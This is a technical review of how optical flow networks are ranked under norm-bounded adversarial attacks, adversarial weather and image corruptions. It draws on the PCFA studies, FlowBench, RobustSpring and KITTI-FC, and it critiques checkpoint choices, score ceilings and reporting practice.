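Developers usually release several sets of weights for a network, called checkpoints, from different stages of training, so the network's name alone doesn't identify which weights were tested. For their PCFA experiments, Schmalfuss and colleagues used checkpoints that had not been fine-tuned on KITTI, but took the accuracy scores from the official KITTI and Sintel leaderboards. Leaderboard entries often come from weights fine-tuned for the benchmark, so the accuracy and robustness that they plot for one network may belong to different sets of weights. An evaluator can avoid this by measuring the clean error and the robustness score on the same checkpoint.

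Networks may also behave differently on frames they were trained on than on unseen ones. In the weather experiments, FlowFormer, GMA, RAFT and FlowNetCRobust used checkpoints fine-tuned on Sintel, and most of the tests ran on Sintel's training frames. This may favour them over FlowNet2 and SpyNet, for which the paper names the third-party implementations but not the data used to train the weights.

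The choice of frames can also change a ranking. The table compares robustness scores under adversarial snow on the full Sintel training set with those on the 115-pair subset.

| | FlowNet2 | FlowNetCRobust | SpyNet | RAFT | GMA | FlowFormer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full training set | 16.83 | 16.28 | 9.94 | 10.32 | 9.85 | 7.10 |
| 115 pairs | 21.37 | 18.23 | 9.99 | 11.20 | 10.90 | 7.22 |

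FlowNet2's score is 27% higher on the subset, while SpyNet's barely changes. GMA scores slightly better than SpyNet on the full set but worse on the subset.

Neighbouring pairs show nearly the same picture, so 115 pairs from 23 scenes contain much less information than 115 unrelated pairs. If scores vary between scenes with a standard deviation of 8 pixels, the mean over 23 scenes has a standard error of about 1.7 pixels, compared with 0.7 for 115 independent pairs. If the evaluator can test only five pairs per scene, spreading them over the scene is better than taking the first five. Since all networks are tested on the same scenes, the evaluator should calculate the difference between two networks' scores in each scene and report how much it varies across scenes.

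### What a strong attack costs

Many of these shortcuts save computation. Optimizing snow for the Sintel test set can take several days on an A100 GPU because running 750 steps for each of about 550 frame pairs requires more than 400,000 passes through the renderer and the network.

Comparing settings multiplies the computation required. Schmalfuss and colleagues optimized seven combinations of particle properties on six networks, a total of 42 runs. On the full Sintel training set, these would have taken about 33 million steps. The 115-pair subset reduced this to 3.6 million.

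When computing time is short, it is usually better to use fewer frame pairs than fewer attack steps. A small, well-spread sample makes the scores noisier, but the evaluator can estimate that noise from the differences between scenes. Too few steps lower all the scores by unknown and possibly unequal amounts, which adding more frames doesn't correct. A quick attack is still useful for finding mistakes before the long run.

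### What others need to repeat a test

Published code helps, but it may not show which settings produced a score, because defaults change and one program may support many settings. The supplement to the PCFA paper lists the target, loss, budget, penalty weight, number of steps and dataset split for each experiment. *A synthetic tubular image dataset with material correspondences and mechanical annotations* documents the network well. It names RAFT's weights and verifies them with a checksum, a short code that changes if the file does. It also states the number of update steps (12), the numerical precision and the random seed. Shared software such as *FlowBench*, by Agnihotri and co-authors, makes it easier to test many networks with the same attacks, although a mistake in the shared code would affect every network's results.

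An evaluator should state:

- **Network:** the implementation, the exact weights and their training data, the number of update steps, and any defence.
- **Input:** the frame size, the colour range, and whether the attack adds its perturbation before or after scaling.
- **Data:** the dataset, its version and split, and the frame pairs used.
- **Attack:** the target, loss, norm and budget, the frames altered, and whether the perturbation is joint or universal.
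- **Optimizer:** the method, starting point, step size, number of steps and random seed.
- **Weather:** the rendering settings, and the score for the same particles on the same frames before optimization.
- **Results:** the clean error, robustness score, target distance and measured norm, with the variation between scenes.
- **Computation:** the hardware, numerical precision and running time.

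## Comparing networks under norm-bounded attacks

In 2022, Schmalfuss and colleagues published the first ranking of flow networks by both accuracy and adversarial robustness. They took the accuracy scores from the official KITTI and Sintel leaderboards. To measure robustness, they ran PCFA on the test frames of both datasets with a zero-flow target, a budget of ε₂ = 0.005 and a separate perturbation for each frame.

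The five networks fell into the same three groups on both datasets. RAFT and GMA were the most accurate, but the attack changed their flow the most. SpyNet was the least accurate, and its flow changed the least. FlowNet2 and PWC-Net were in between on both measures. Schmalfuss and colleagues saw this as a sign of a trade-off between accuracy and robustness, which Tsipras and colleagues had already described for image classifiers.

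The ranking shows that accurate networks such as RAFT and GMA can be fragile. A trade-off between accuracy and robustness is a stronger claim, which requires that SpyNet's low score reflects real stability rather than the way the score works, and that the pattern also holds for other networks.

### Different weights for accuracy and robustness

The leaderboard scores and the PCFA scores may belong to different weights of the same network, and the choice of weights can change the error greatly. *Towards Reliable Sea Ice Drift Estimation in the Arctic* (2025) reproduces error figures from PTLFlow, a software library of flow networks. RAFT's error on KITTI 2015 is 5.018 pixels with weights trained on synthetic scenes, 1.555 with the Sintel weights and 0.643 with the KITTI weights. The last figure is too optimistic because fine-tuning used the same frames as the evaluation.

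The mismatch probably did not change the order of the networks on KITTI. Schrodi and colleagues measured clean errors there for networks that were not fine-tuned on KITTI, and these errors fit the three groups, although they did not measure GMA.

### The ranking follows the length of the clean flow

The ceiling on zero-flow scores is a more serious problem because it equals the mean length of the clean flow, so it is lower for networks that predict little motion.

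Schmalfuss and colleagues do not report the mean length of the clean flow for each network, but another of their experiments gives an estimate. In it, they optimized universal perturbations towards the negative-flow target, which initially lies twice the mean clean length from the prediction. SpyNet's prediction ended 29.93 pixels from this target, so its clean flow has a mean length of at least 14.97 pixels if the attack did not push the prediction farther away than it started. For RAFT, the same method gives 30.5 pixels, about 6% below the known value of 32.37.

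The table gives this estimate for all five networks on the KITTI test frames. The last two columns show what percentage of the initial distance to the target remained after a frame-specific attack with clipping. These percentages are slightly too high where the estimated length is too low.

| | Estimated mean clean flow, in pixels | Distance left, zero-flow target | Distance left, negative-flow target |
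|---|---|---|---|
| SpyNet | 15.0 | 30% | 51% |
| PWC-Net | 20.3 | 21% | 33% |
| FlowNet2 | 22.5 | 14% | 33% |
| GMA | 29.9 | 12% | 28% |
| RAFT | 30.5 | 12% | 33% |

The clean lengths put the networks into the same three groups as the ranking. If PCFA had completely erased every network's flow, SpyNet would still have had the best robustness score, followed by PWC-Net and FlowNet2, with GMA and RAFT last. The estimate for SpyNet slightly exceeds the 14.3-pixel limit implied by Agnihotri and colleagues' figures, so the two experiments must have differed in some detail, but this hardly affects the comparison.

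SpyNet still looks the most robust after the correction, since both attacks left it proportionally farther from the target than any other network. The evidence for differences among the other four is weaker. With the zero-flow target, PWC-Net and FlowNet2 kept somewhat more of their predicted motion than RAFT and GMA did. With the negative-flow target, the remaining distance was similar for all four.

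The universal perturbations on Sintel support the ranking better. They changed the flow of RAFT and GMA more than twice as much as that of PWC-Net and FlowNet2. SpyNet's flow changed least, a quarter as much as RAFT's. These scores are far below what erasing the flow completely would produce, so differences in clean flow length would have to be very large to explain the gap between RAFT and SpyNet.

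### Six networks on the Sintel training frames

In 2023, Schmalfuss and colleagues attacked six networks on the Sintel training set. They left out PWC-Net and added FlowFormer and FlowNetCRobust. PCFA used the same settings as in the 2022 ranking, and I-FGSM took 25 steps with a bound of ε∞ = 0.005. The table shows the robustness scores in pixels.

| | SpyNet | FlowNet2 | GMA | RAFT | FlowNetCRobust | FlowFormer |
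|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCFA | 7.83 | 11.77 | 12.83 | 12.96 | 13.82 | 14.68 |
| I-FGSM | 5.07 | 7.58 | 11.40 | 11.07 | 13.69 | 12.35 |

SpyNet and FlowNet2 again have the lowest scores under both attacks. FlowFormer, which Schmalfuss and colleagues chose partly for its top accuracy, has the highest score under PCFA. These results fit a trade-off between accuracy and robustness, although the networks rank differently under adversarial snow.

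FlowNetCRobust does not fit the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. It has the second-highest score under PCFA and the highest under I-FGSM, yet Schmalfuss and colleagues count it among the less accurate networks. Its clean error on KITTI is almost the same as FlowNet2's, but I-FGSM changed its flow on Sintel nearly twice as much as FlowNet2's. The accuracy and robustness figures come from different datasets, and probably from different weights, but they provide no evidence that FlowNetCRobust gained accuracy at the expense of robustness.

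The six networks also provide less evidence than their number suggests. GMA and FlowFormer both build on RAFT, so the three accurate networks may share a weakness unrelated to accuracy. The four networks with the highest scores are also the only ones fine-tuned on Sintel. Fine-tuning could have made them more sensitive, or it could just have trained them to predict the full motion in these frames, which raises their maximum possible score.

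PCFA appears to have nearly reached this ceiling. According to Agnihotri and colleagues' figures, RAFT's mean clean flow on Sintel's final pass is at most 13.6 pixels. If the same limit applies here, RAFT's 12.96 pixels are at least 95% of the maximum for an attack that does not overshoot. The other three networks fine-tuned on Sintel should have ceilings close to RAFT's, because a network's mean flow length differs from the true mean by at most its clean error. For example, PTLFlow reports an error of only 1.218 pixels for RAFT's Sintel weights on the final pass.

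Near the ceiling, differences in fragility barely affect the score. If two networks each predict 13 pixels of motion, and an attack needs the full budget to erase the first network's flow but only a tenth of the budget to erase the second's, both score 13. FlowNetCRobust may be near its ceiling, because it scored 13.69 pixels under I-FGSM and only 13.82 under PCFA. SpyNet and FlowNet2 scored more than 50% higher under PCFA than under I-FGSM.

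I-FGSM had weaker effects than PCFA and probably separates the fragile networks better, since its highest score is 2.7 times its lowest, compared with 1.9 times for PCFA. A better test would be to run PCFA at several smaller budgets and report the budget at which each network loses half its estimated motion. Schmalfuss and colleagues ran PCFA at five budgets in 2022, but only on the original five networks.

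### Making a single network more robust

Networks that differ in accuracy often differ in many aspects of design and training too. Changing one network and measuring its accuracy and robustness again is a more direct test of the trade-off between them.

Schrodi and colleagues fine-tuned RAFT on KITTI frames that they attacked with I-FGSM during training. As they raised the perturbation bound from 0.002 to 0.02, RAFT's error on clean frames rose from 5.47 pixels to 5.96, 7.13, 8.96 and 10.15. The larger bounds also made RAFT more robust, so in this experiment it gained robustness but lost accuracy.

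A University of Stuttgart thesis, *Filter dictionaries for optical flow prediction with RAFT*, changed the architecture instead, replacing freely learned filters with combinations of fixed ones, such as derivatives of a Gaussian (a smooth bell-shaped curve). In RAFT's update block, which repeatedly corrects the flow estimate, two of these filter sets made the network up to 20% more robust against PCFA but less accurate.

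Both experiments point to a trade-off between accuracy and robustness within RAFT, but neither shows that it is unavoidable. A different training method might have achieved the same robustness with a smaller loss of accuracy. The experiments also provide little evidence about whether the difference between SpyNet and RAFT has the same cause.

Adding random noise during training takes less computation than training on adversarial examples, but it does not seem to be enough to make a network robust. Schmalfuss and colleagues point out that FlowFormer was trained with random noise and still had the highest PCFA score. Most random patterns barely affect the flow, so a network can learn to ignore them and remain sensitive to the few patterns that an optimizer would find.

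### FlowBench and its 57 checkpoints

*FlowBench*, by Agnihotri and co-authors, covers far more networks than the PCFA comparisons. It tests 57 checkpoints on three datasets with nine adversarial attacks and 23 common image corruptions, such as blur or noise. Several checkpoints can have the same architecture, as the three sets of RAFT weights in PTLFlow do.

Besides accuracy, FlowBench examines a network's reliability, which is how well it copes with attacks and corruptions, and its generalization, which is how well it performs on data unlike its training data. Across the checkpoints, the networks with the best accuracy on standard benchmarks consistently lacked both. Agnihotri and co-authors also report that the correlations among accuracy, reliability and generalization depend on design choices and the number of parameters.

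The main finding agrees with the 2022 ranking on RAFT and GMA, the accurate but fragile networks. It does not by itself confirm that inaccurate networks such as SpyNet are more robust, because the accurate networks would also be fragile if every network were, and there would then be no trade-off between accuracy and robustness. The two studies are not fully independent, since Schmalfuss and Bruhn worked on both.

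The number of parameters explains little of the 2022 robustness ranking. FlowNet2 has about 18 times as many parameters as PWC-Net, yet both are in the same group. SpyNet is the smallest and most robust of the three, but it also matches frames differently from the other two, so its size may not be the reason.

FlowBench's finding on generalization seems to conflict with *On the Generalization of Optical Flow* (Bauer, Bruhn and Schmalfuss, 2025), which tested 20 models on six datasets and found that accuracy on familiar data predicts accuracy on unfamiliar data. The two results are compatible if FlowBench measures the relative drop in performance. Suppose model A has an error of 1 pixel on familiar data and 5 on unfamiliar data, while model B has errors of 3 and 8. A is more accurate on both, but its error grows fivefold, while B's grows less than threefold.

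Bauer and colleagues address this by testing whether a model does better on unfamiliar data than its ordinary accuracy would predict. They call this effective robustness and found it was high in models that process the image at several scales without attention. The method would also suit adversarial attacks. An evaluator could fit a curve of robustness against clean error over many checkpoints, then look for networks that are more robust than others of similar accuracy. Six networks are too few for such a curve, but 57 checkpoints might be enough.

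Their findings on architecture only partly carry over to attacks. SpyNet and PWC-Net, which process the image at several scales without attention, both withstood PCFA better than RAFT did in 2022. But attention made little difference between RAFT and GMA, the pair in which its effect is easiest to isolate. GMA adds attention to RAFT, and the two had almost the same scores on the Sintel training frames.

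### Fine detail

Researchers have offered several explanations for why some networks are more fragile than others. For example, Schmalfuss and colleagues suggest, based on their universal perturbations, that RAFT and GMA rely on fine image detail.

SpyNet's design suggests why it would be less sensitive to such detail. It first estimates flow from a strongly reduced copy of each frame, and shrinking an image averages neighbouring pixels. If a perturbation brightens one pixel by two colour levels and darkens the next by two, the average does not change. The attack needs broad patterns to affect this coarse estimate, which leaves it fewer options. SpyNet's later stages process the fine patterns, but they only correct the coarse estimate.

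On Sintel, however, the perturbations optimized for all the other networks, including SpyNet, also strongly changed RAFT's flow. RAFT must therefore also be sensitive to patterns not optimized for how it uses detail.

### Receptive fields before the cost volume

Schrodi and colleagues attribute vulnerability to a narrow receptive field before the cost volume. Their explanation has the strongest experimental support, but that support comes from patch attacks. They trained variants of FlowNetC with receptive fields from 19 to 103 pixels wide and found that wider fields generally lowered the error under attack. The two variants with larger filters (5 × 5 instead of 3 × 3 pixels) did worse than this trend, so the width of the field is not the only factor.

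They also tried to make RAFT vulnerable by replacing the layers before its cost volume with FlowNetC's and removing its context encoder, a separate set of layers that passes information about the first frame directly to the update block. The table shows the errors on KITTI, in pixels, with the 102-pixel-wide striped disc at the most damaging position.

| | Clean error | Error with disc |
|---|---|---|
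| Original RAFT | 5.86 | 8.69 |
| Without context encoder | 6.88 | 10.09 |
| With FlowNetC's encoder | 5.84 | 10.50 |
| Both changes | 6.33 | 19.12 |

Either change alone raised the error under attack by less than 2 pixels, but the two together more than doubled it. The narrow receptive field seems to raise the error mainly when the network has no other source of information about the scene.

A wide receptive field helps against a patch because it includes undisturbed surroundings. There is little reason to expect the same benefit against faint perturbations of the whole image, which leave no surroundings undisturbed. A wider field may even help the attacker, since more pixels influence each feature vector. A field 31 pixels wide covers 961 pixels, while one 106 pixels wide covers 11,236.

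Schrodi and colleagues distinguish the patch from a classical adversarial attack, describing it as something that makes local matching harder. In their tests, untargeted I-FGSM attacks with bounds from 0.002 to 0.02 considerably increased the errors of FlowNetCRobust, PWC-Net and RAFT.

The Sintel scores also give no evidence that a wide receptive field protects against norm-bounded perturbations, although it does protect against repeating patterns in a patch. FlowNetCRobust has a receptive field of 103 pixels before its cost volume, almost as wide as RAFT's, and was among the most fragile networks. FlowNet2 begins with a FlowNetC, whose field is much narrower, yet it had lower scores than both FlowNetCRobust and RAFT.

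### Sensitivity and the Lipschitz constant

The Lipschitz constant describes fragility more generally. The PCFA results on Sintel, combined with the formula that links this constant to the robustness score, imply lower bounds of about 640 for SpyNet and 1,200 for FlowFormer.

Both figures are lower bounds, so they do not show that FlowFormer's constant is larger. SpyNet's true constant could be 5,000. The bound also depends on the frames. PCFA's best zero-flow result for RAFT on KITTI implies a constant of at least 2,400, but its score on Sintel implies only 1,060, partly because KITTI has greater motion, which raises the largest bound the attack can give. An upper bound would allow a firmer comparison, but Schmalfuss and colleagues note that deriving one requires a separate analysis of each architecture and is difficult for networks as varied as these.

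It is also nearly circular to say that an attack changed RAFT's flow greatly because RAFT has a large Lipschitz constant, unless something else explains why the constant is large.

Accuracy itself could account for some of a network's vulnerability to these attacks. Suppose a dark road has texture that varies by only one colour level out of 255. In one frame pair the road is still, and in another it moves by 30 pixels. If the first frames are identical, the second frames differ by at most one level at any pixel, which is well within PCFA's budget. A network that gets both pairs right must change its output by 30 pixels in response to this difference, so its Lipschitz constant is at least about 4,400. A network that ignores such faint texture may give the same answer for both pairs, which makes it robust but wrong about at least one of them.

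This example gives a reason to expect some trade-off in scenes with very little texture. It would also explain why a network with coarse, inaccurate estimates might be stable. But the argument does not extend to well-textured scenes, where a perturbation of one colour level does not turn one plausible motion into another. There, the ordinary triangle inequality applies:

robustness score ≤ clean error + attacked error,

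as long as the correct flow stays the same. A network that is accurate both with and without the perturbation must therefore be robust, so accuracy and robustness are compatible in principle.

Accurate networks may be more fragile partly because they use weak evidence, such as faint texture. An evaluator could test this by measuring the change in flow separately for regions with strong and weak texture. If accurate networks are more fragile only where the texture is weak, the result would support this explanation. If they are just as fragile where the texture is strong, something else must be the cause. Neither PCFA comparison breaks its scores down this way.

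### Networks and attacks outside the rankings

The two PCFA comparisons cover seven networks in total, none newer than 2022. They omit GMFlow, SEA-RAFT and newer designs without a cost volume, such as those in *Removing Cost Volumes from Optical Flow Estimators* (2025). Most explanations of fragility involve the matching step. SpyNet, which has no cost volume, was the most robust network under PCFA, but it also predicts short vectors and starts from a coarse estimate. Testing a recent, accurate network without a cost volume would help separate these factors.

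Recent attacks add little to the ranking. The infrared attack by You et al. selects from many adversarial light patterns prepared in advance and displays them in real time, so it changes the physical scene and has no norm bound. *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* uses a norm-bounded one-frame PGD attack, but to evaluate a defence rather than to rank networks. Comparing newer networks with older ones would require running PCFA, or a stronger attack, on all of them with the same frames and several perturbation budgets, and reporting each network's mean clean flow length.

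## Comparing networks under weather and image corruptions

FlowFormer was the least robust of six networks under PCFA but the most robust under adversarial snow, while FlowNet2 fell from second best to last. Schmalfuss and colleagues ran both attacks on the Sintel training frames. The table shows each network's rank under PCFA and its scores under three kinds of adversarial weather, measured in pixels, where lower is better. The snow scores cover the full training set, while the rain and sparks scores cover the 115-pair subset.

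| | Rank under PCFA | Adversarial snow | Adversarial rain | Adversarial sparks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlowFormer | 6 | 7.10 | 5.82 | 6.41 |
| GMA | 3 | 9.85 | 8.22 | 9.39 |
| SpyNet | 1 | 9.94 | 8.37 | 8.25 |
| RAFT | 4 | 10.32 | 9.53 | 8.72 |
| FlowNetCRobust | 5 | 16.28 | 19.85 | 19.54 |
| FlowNet2 | 2 | 16.83 | 21.95 | 22.76 |

Schmalfuss and colleagues conclude that the accurate networks, which do worst under norm-bounded attacks, withstand adversarial snow best. FlowFormer and FlowNet2 account for most of this reversal. RAFT and FlowNetCRobust keep their ranks, and GMA moves one place. The rank correlation between the PCFA and snow scores is only −0.31, whereas a complete reversal would give −1.

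SpyNet's score under snow lies between those of GMA and RAFT, which does not fit their conclusion that SpyNet and FlowNet2 are less accurate networks that overreact to snow. Under sparks, only FlowFormer does better than SpyNet. SpyNet's short flow vectors may help it against this zero-flow attack too.

SpyNet falls behind the accurate networks under random weather, which has no target flow. Schmalfuss and colleagues tested random snow, rain, sparks and fog on both Sintel and KITTI. In all eight cases, the accurate networks (RAFT, GMA and FlowFormer) had lower, and therefore better, scores than the other three. The ranking among these accurate networks is less consistent. FlowFormer did best under snow on Sintel, but on KITTI its score was 4.21 pixels, compared with 3.27 for GMA and 3.08 for RAFT.

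### How far the particles' motion spreads

Schmalfuss and colleagues explain the result by the level of detail in the flow. In their view, an accurate network detects the motion of a single snowflake and keeps it near the flake, while a less accurate one spreads the motion over a larger area. Suppose a flake moves 30 pixels relative to a still background. If the network assigns this motion to a block of 40 × 40 pixels instead of 10 × 10, 1,600 vectors change instead of 100, and the flake adds 16 times as much to the robustness score.

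The evidence is a set of example images, with no measurement of how far the errors spread. The flow fields of RAFT and FlowFormer show small circles around the particles, while those of FlowNet2, FlowNetCRobust and SpyNet show little detail.

In the RobustSpring benchmark by Oei and colleagues, snow alters about 60% of the pixels. It changes between 33% and 41% of the flow vectors by more than 1 pixel for RAFT, GMA, FlowFormer and MS-RAFT+, a version of RAFT that works at several image scales. The share is 69% for FlowNet2, 74% for SpyNet and 91% for PWC-Net. This fits the explanation, but SEA-RAFT (61%) and GMFlow (71%) are also fairly accurate, and snow still changes most of their vectors.

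Oei and colleagues also cite their test without the altered pixels as support, but it fits the explanation less well. If accurate networks kept the error on the particles, removing the rain pixels should have lowered their scores sharply, but the scores hardly changed. Rain alters so much of the image that most of the remaining pixels are probably close to a streak, so the test can't distinguish an error that reaches 5 pixels beyond a raindrop from one that reaches 50. Plotting the change in flow against the distance to the nearest particle would be a better check.

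### RobustSpring and its 20 corruptions

RobustSpring (ICLR 2026) applies 20 corruptions to Spring's 2,000 test frames without optimizing them against any network. The corruptions are three colour changes, five kinds of blur, four kinds of noise, three losses of image quality (pixelation, JPEG compression and elastic distortion) and five weather effects (snow, rain, fog, frost and spatter, which imitates droplets on the lens). Oei and colleagues release only corrupted test frames, to discourage developers from training on the corruptions.

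The benchmark gives each corruption a single strength, set by image similarity (SSIM). A small user study checked these settings for five of the corruptions. In each of 140 trials, a participant saw a clean frame and three corrupted versions, with SSIM values of 0.95, 0.7 and 0.2, and picked the one that looked reasonably corrupted. Participants chose the benchmark's setting 87% of the time.

The table shows results for nine networks, in pixels. The clean error is measured against Spring's ground truth, and all other columns are robustness scores. The last two columns are averages of the published scores.

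| | Clean error | Mean | Median | Rain | Snow | Mean of four noises | Mean without rain and snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEA-RAFT | 0.36 | 2.96 | 1.20 | 16.73 | 8.54 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| GMFlow | 0.94 | 2.98 | 1.92 | 8.60 | 3.60 | 4.7 | 2.6 |
| MS-RAFT+ | 0.64 | 3.62 | 1.71 | 19.99 | 4.69 | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| FlowFormer | 0.72 | 3.77 | 2.14 | 11.13 | 7.92 | 6.3 | 3.1 |
| GMA | 0.91 | 4.03 | 1.39 | 33.00 | 5.30 | 3.8 | 2.4 |
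| SpyNet | 4.16 | 4.29 | 2.82 | 18.20 | 12.08 | 2.2 | 3.1 |
| RAFT | 1.48 | 5.64 | 2.60 | 42.41 | 7.16 | 6.8 | 3.5 |
| FlowNet2 | 1.04 | 7.01 | 1.47 | 63.71 | 39.79 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| PWC-Net | 2.29 | 7.25 | 2.77 | 40.18 | 39.73 | 2.9 | 3.6 |

Rain has a large effect on the means. It is one of 20 corruptions but accounts for 45% of FlowNet2's total, 38% of RAFT's and only 14% of GMFlow's. Without rain and snow, FlowNet2 rises from eighth place to second.

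The median is less affected by such extremes. Oei and colleagues write that GMA has the lowest median, but in their tables SEA-RAFT's is 1.20 pixels and GMA's is 1.39. They also rank the networks with the Schulze method, a voting procedure that compares every pair of networks by the number of corruptions on which each one does better. SEA-RAFT comes first in all three rankings, while RAFT comes seventh by mean and median and last by the Schulze method.

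Oei and colleagues state that they used no network fine-tuned on Spring, but their appendix lists SEA-RAFT's weights as "Spring (M)". If these weights were fine-tuned on Spring's training scenes, that may explain part of SEA-RAFT's accuracy and robustness, and therefore part of its lead.

More accurate networks tend to be more robust on this benchmark, although Oei and colleagues call the trend weak. The rank correlation between clean error and mean robustness score is 0.78 for all nine networks and 0.69 without SEA-RAFT. Replacing the mean with the median also gives 0.78 for all nine, so rain alone does not produce the trend. But five of the networks are RAFT or close relatives of it, so the nine results are not independent.

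### Noise gives a different order

FlowNet2 has the lowest average score under noise, and SpyNet and PWC-Net also do well. RAFT, FlowFormer and MS-RAFT+ have the highest scores. The order is similar under PCFA, where SpyNet, FlowNet2 and PWC-Net were more robust than RAFT and GMA. Oei and colleagues suggest that accurate networks depend on fine image detail, which both noise and norm-bounded attacks disturb.

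An accurate network can also be stable under noise. SEA-RAFT has the lowest clean error of the nine networks and is almost as stable under noise as FlowNet2. Oei and colleagues attribute the stability of both networks to their "stacked" design. But SEA-RAFT is a simplified RAFT, and RAFT has the highest (worst) noise score, so differences in training may matter at least as much. FlowFormer's developers trained it with random noise, yet it has the second-highest noise score, so such training is not sufficient for stability.

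A network's stability under noise is also a poor predictor of its stability under other changes. Lowering the contrast changes SpyNet's flow by 8.23 pixels and every other network's by at most 2.98. SpyNet's flow also changes the most when brightness or saturation is altered. Unlike noise, these changes leave most edges and textures intact.

### Does RobustSpring predict results on real images?

Oei and colleagues compared their noise results on RobustSpring with results on KITTI's real photographs. They estimated the noise in each KITTI frame and selected the noisiest 10%, 20 frames in all. Because these frames have no clean versions, the researchers subtracted each network's error on the other frames from its error on the noisy ones. They then divided this difference by the network's ordinary error to make the two datasets comparable. Networks that were relatively robust to noise on RobustSpring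 were also relatively robust on KITTI. The exception was FlowFormer, which did better on KITTI than expected, possibly because it had memorized KITTI scenes during training.

This evidence is encouraging but limited. The estimated noise in the selected frames is between 2.4 and 3.5 colour levels, while RobustSpring's Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of about 29. Ten of the 20 frames are numbers 60 to 69 in the dataset, so they may show similar scenes, and a network's error on them could be due to the scenery as much as the noise. The test also covers only noise, so it is still unknown whether the snow and rain scores predict performance in real bad weather.

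Other researchers have begun to use the benchmark. *Foundation Model Driven Optical Flow* (2026) describes a competition entry with a clean error of 1.411 pixels and a mean robustness score of 3.328. The competition ranks entries by the sum of the two, which is 4.739 for this entry. By the triangle inequality, this sum is an upper bound on the average error under corruption, as long as the corruption does not change the correct flow. Ranking by the sum therefore rewards stability without favoring a network that always outputs the same flow.

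### KITTI-FC and GoPro-FC

*Towards Dependable Optical Flow* uses real video instead of animation. Its latest version tests 33 variants of 17 methods with up to 24 corruptions at five strengths. It has two benchmarks, KITTI-FC and GoPro-FC. KITTI-FC has 80 KITTI pairs for testing and another 120 reserved for training. GoPro-FC has five video sequences from a moving GoPro camera, sampled at 10 and 30 frames per second. Both benchmarks can measure how far a corruption moves the prediction, but only KITTI-FC can also measure how much it raises the error, because the GoPro footage has no ground truth.

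KITTI-FC also separates the effects of training and architecture. The researchers trained all the supervised networks on the same datasets, without KITTI, then fine-tuned each one on the 120 clean KITTI pairs. The table shows results in pixels for six networks before and after fine-tuning. SAMFlow-H uses features from a large image-segmentation network, and DPFlow is a recent network that processes the image at several scales.

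| | Clean error | Snow score | JPEG score |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAFT | 4.3 → 1.8 | 12.2 → 35.2 | 7.6 → 4.6 |
| GMA | 4.2 → 2.4 | 12.0 → 51.1 | 7.5 → 4.2 |
| FlowFormer | 4.8 → 1.7 | 12.0 → 21.4 | 6.5 → 2.8 |
| SEA-RAFT | 3.8 → 1.7 | 14.0 → 43.6 | 8.4 → 3.9 |
| SAMFlow-H | 3.8 → 1.5 | 8.6 → 10.0 | 5.2 → 2.1 |
| DPFlow | 3.8 → 1.5 | 11.9 → 11.1 | 6.4 → 1.9 |

Fine-tuning made all 14 supervised variants more accurate on clean frames and more stable under JPEG compression, but it made 13 of them less stable under snow, some by a factor of three or four. SEA-RAFT became more stable under 18 of the 20 corruptions on KITTI-FC; the exceptions were snow and camera motion blur.

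After fine-tuning, snow changed SEA-RAFT's prediction by 43.6 pixels and raised its error against the ground truth by 42.5 pixels, so the snow scores do not simply reflect correct estimates of the flakes' motion. *Towards Dependable Optical Flow* gives no specific reason why snow is such an exception.

Before fine-tuning, RAFT, GMA and FlowFormer all have snow scores between 12.0 and 12.2 pixels. FlowFormer's lead under snow on Sintel therefore disappears when the networks share training data. The snow also differs between the two tests, though, because KITTI-FC draws new flakes in each frame.

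In a further experiment, RAFT's score, averaged over the five strengths, rose from 12.0 to 26.0 pixels when both frames received the same snow in the same place. Matching flakes probably look like a motionless surface, whereas unrelated flakes offer no consistent motion to follow. This supports rendering snow consistently across frames, since snow without matching flakes may make the test too easy.

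KITTI-FC also casts doubt on image similarity as a measure of difficulty. The researchers compared JPEG compression with changes in colour saturation on 33 image pairs that both had altered by a similar amount, as measured by SSIM and a second similarity measure. JPEG moved RAFT's prediction by 8.00 pixels and saturation moved it by 1.37. They suggest that JPEG destroys the local detail a network needs for matching, while saturation leaves it largely intact. Equal SSIM values in RobustSpring therefore do not guarantee that its corruptions are equally hard.

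Scores from the two benchmarks are not interchangeable either. With the same RAFT weights and nearly the same SSIM, JPEG compression moved the prediction by 10.64 pixels on KITTI-FC but only 3.19 on RobustSpring. Glass blur, which shuffles nearby pixels, gave almost equal scores of 1.08 and 1.05 pixels.

On GoPro-FC, scores are higher at 10 frames per second than at 30, partly because objects move farther between frames. In a sample of 200 pairs at each rate, JPEG compression moved RAFT's prediction by 3.11 pixels at 10 frames per second and by 1.30 at 30. Relative to the predicted motion, the change was smaller at 10 frames per second (10%) than at 30 (14%). The networks also rank differently on GoPro-FC than on KITTI-FC. For the five methods the researchers could compare directly, the rank correlation between the two benchmarks was only 0.30, too low to identify a network that is robust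 everywhere.

### Effective robustness to new datasets

A network may also fail on clean images that differ from its training data. Bauer and colleagues tested this with 20 variants of 13 architectures. All were trained on the same synthetic scenes of chairs and other flying objects, except that SEA-RAFT was also trained on another dataset. They used FlyingThings3D, one of the training datasets, as the familiar test data and six other datasets, including Sintel, KITTI and Spring, as the new data.

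The comparison uses the WAUC to measure accuracy. This is a weighted average of the share of pixels whose error is below each of 100 thresholds, from 0.05 to 5 pixels, and smaller thresholds carry more weight. A pixel with an error of 1 pixel contributes 66% of the maximum, one with an error of 3 pixels contributes 17%, and one with an error above 5 pixels contributes nothing. A few huge errors therefore cannot dominate the WAUC, though they can dominate the average endpoint error.

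For each new dataset, Bauer and colleagues fitted a curve β that predicts a network's accuracy there from its accuracy on the familiar data,

logit β(x) = a · logit(x) + b, where logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)),

and defined effective robustness as

ER = WAUC on new data − β(WAUC on familiar data).

For example, if the curve predicts 60% on KITTI and a network reaches 62%, its effective robustness is +2 percentage points. The table shows some of the results, averaged over the six new datasets.

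| | WAUC on familiar data | Mean effective robustness |
|---|---|---|
| FlowNet2 | 69.14% | +2.66 |
| GMA | 78.44% | +0.96 |
| RAFT | 78.80% | +1.69 |
| FlowFormer | 82.03% | −0.04 |
| GMFlow+ | 84.22% | −2.59 |
| SEA-RAFT (M) | 85.39% | −0.68 |
| MS-RAFT+ | 86.21% | +0.78 |

A network with negative effective robustness can still be accurate on new data. SEA-RAFT may still beat FlowNet2 on new data, but by less than its lead on familiar data would suggest. Effective robustness can even rise when a network becomes less accurate on familiar data and stays equally accurate on new data, so Bauer and colleagues recommend always reporting plain accuracy as well.

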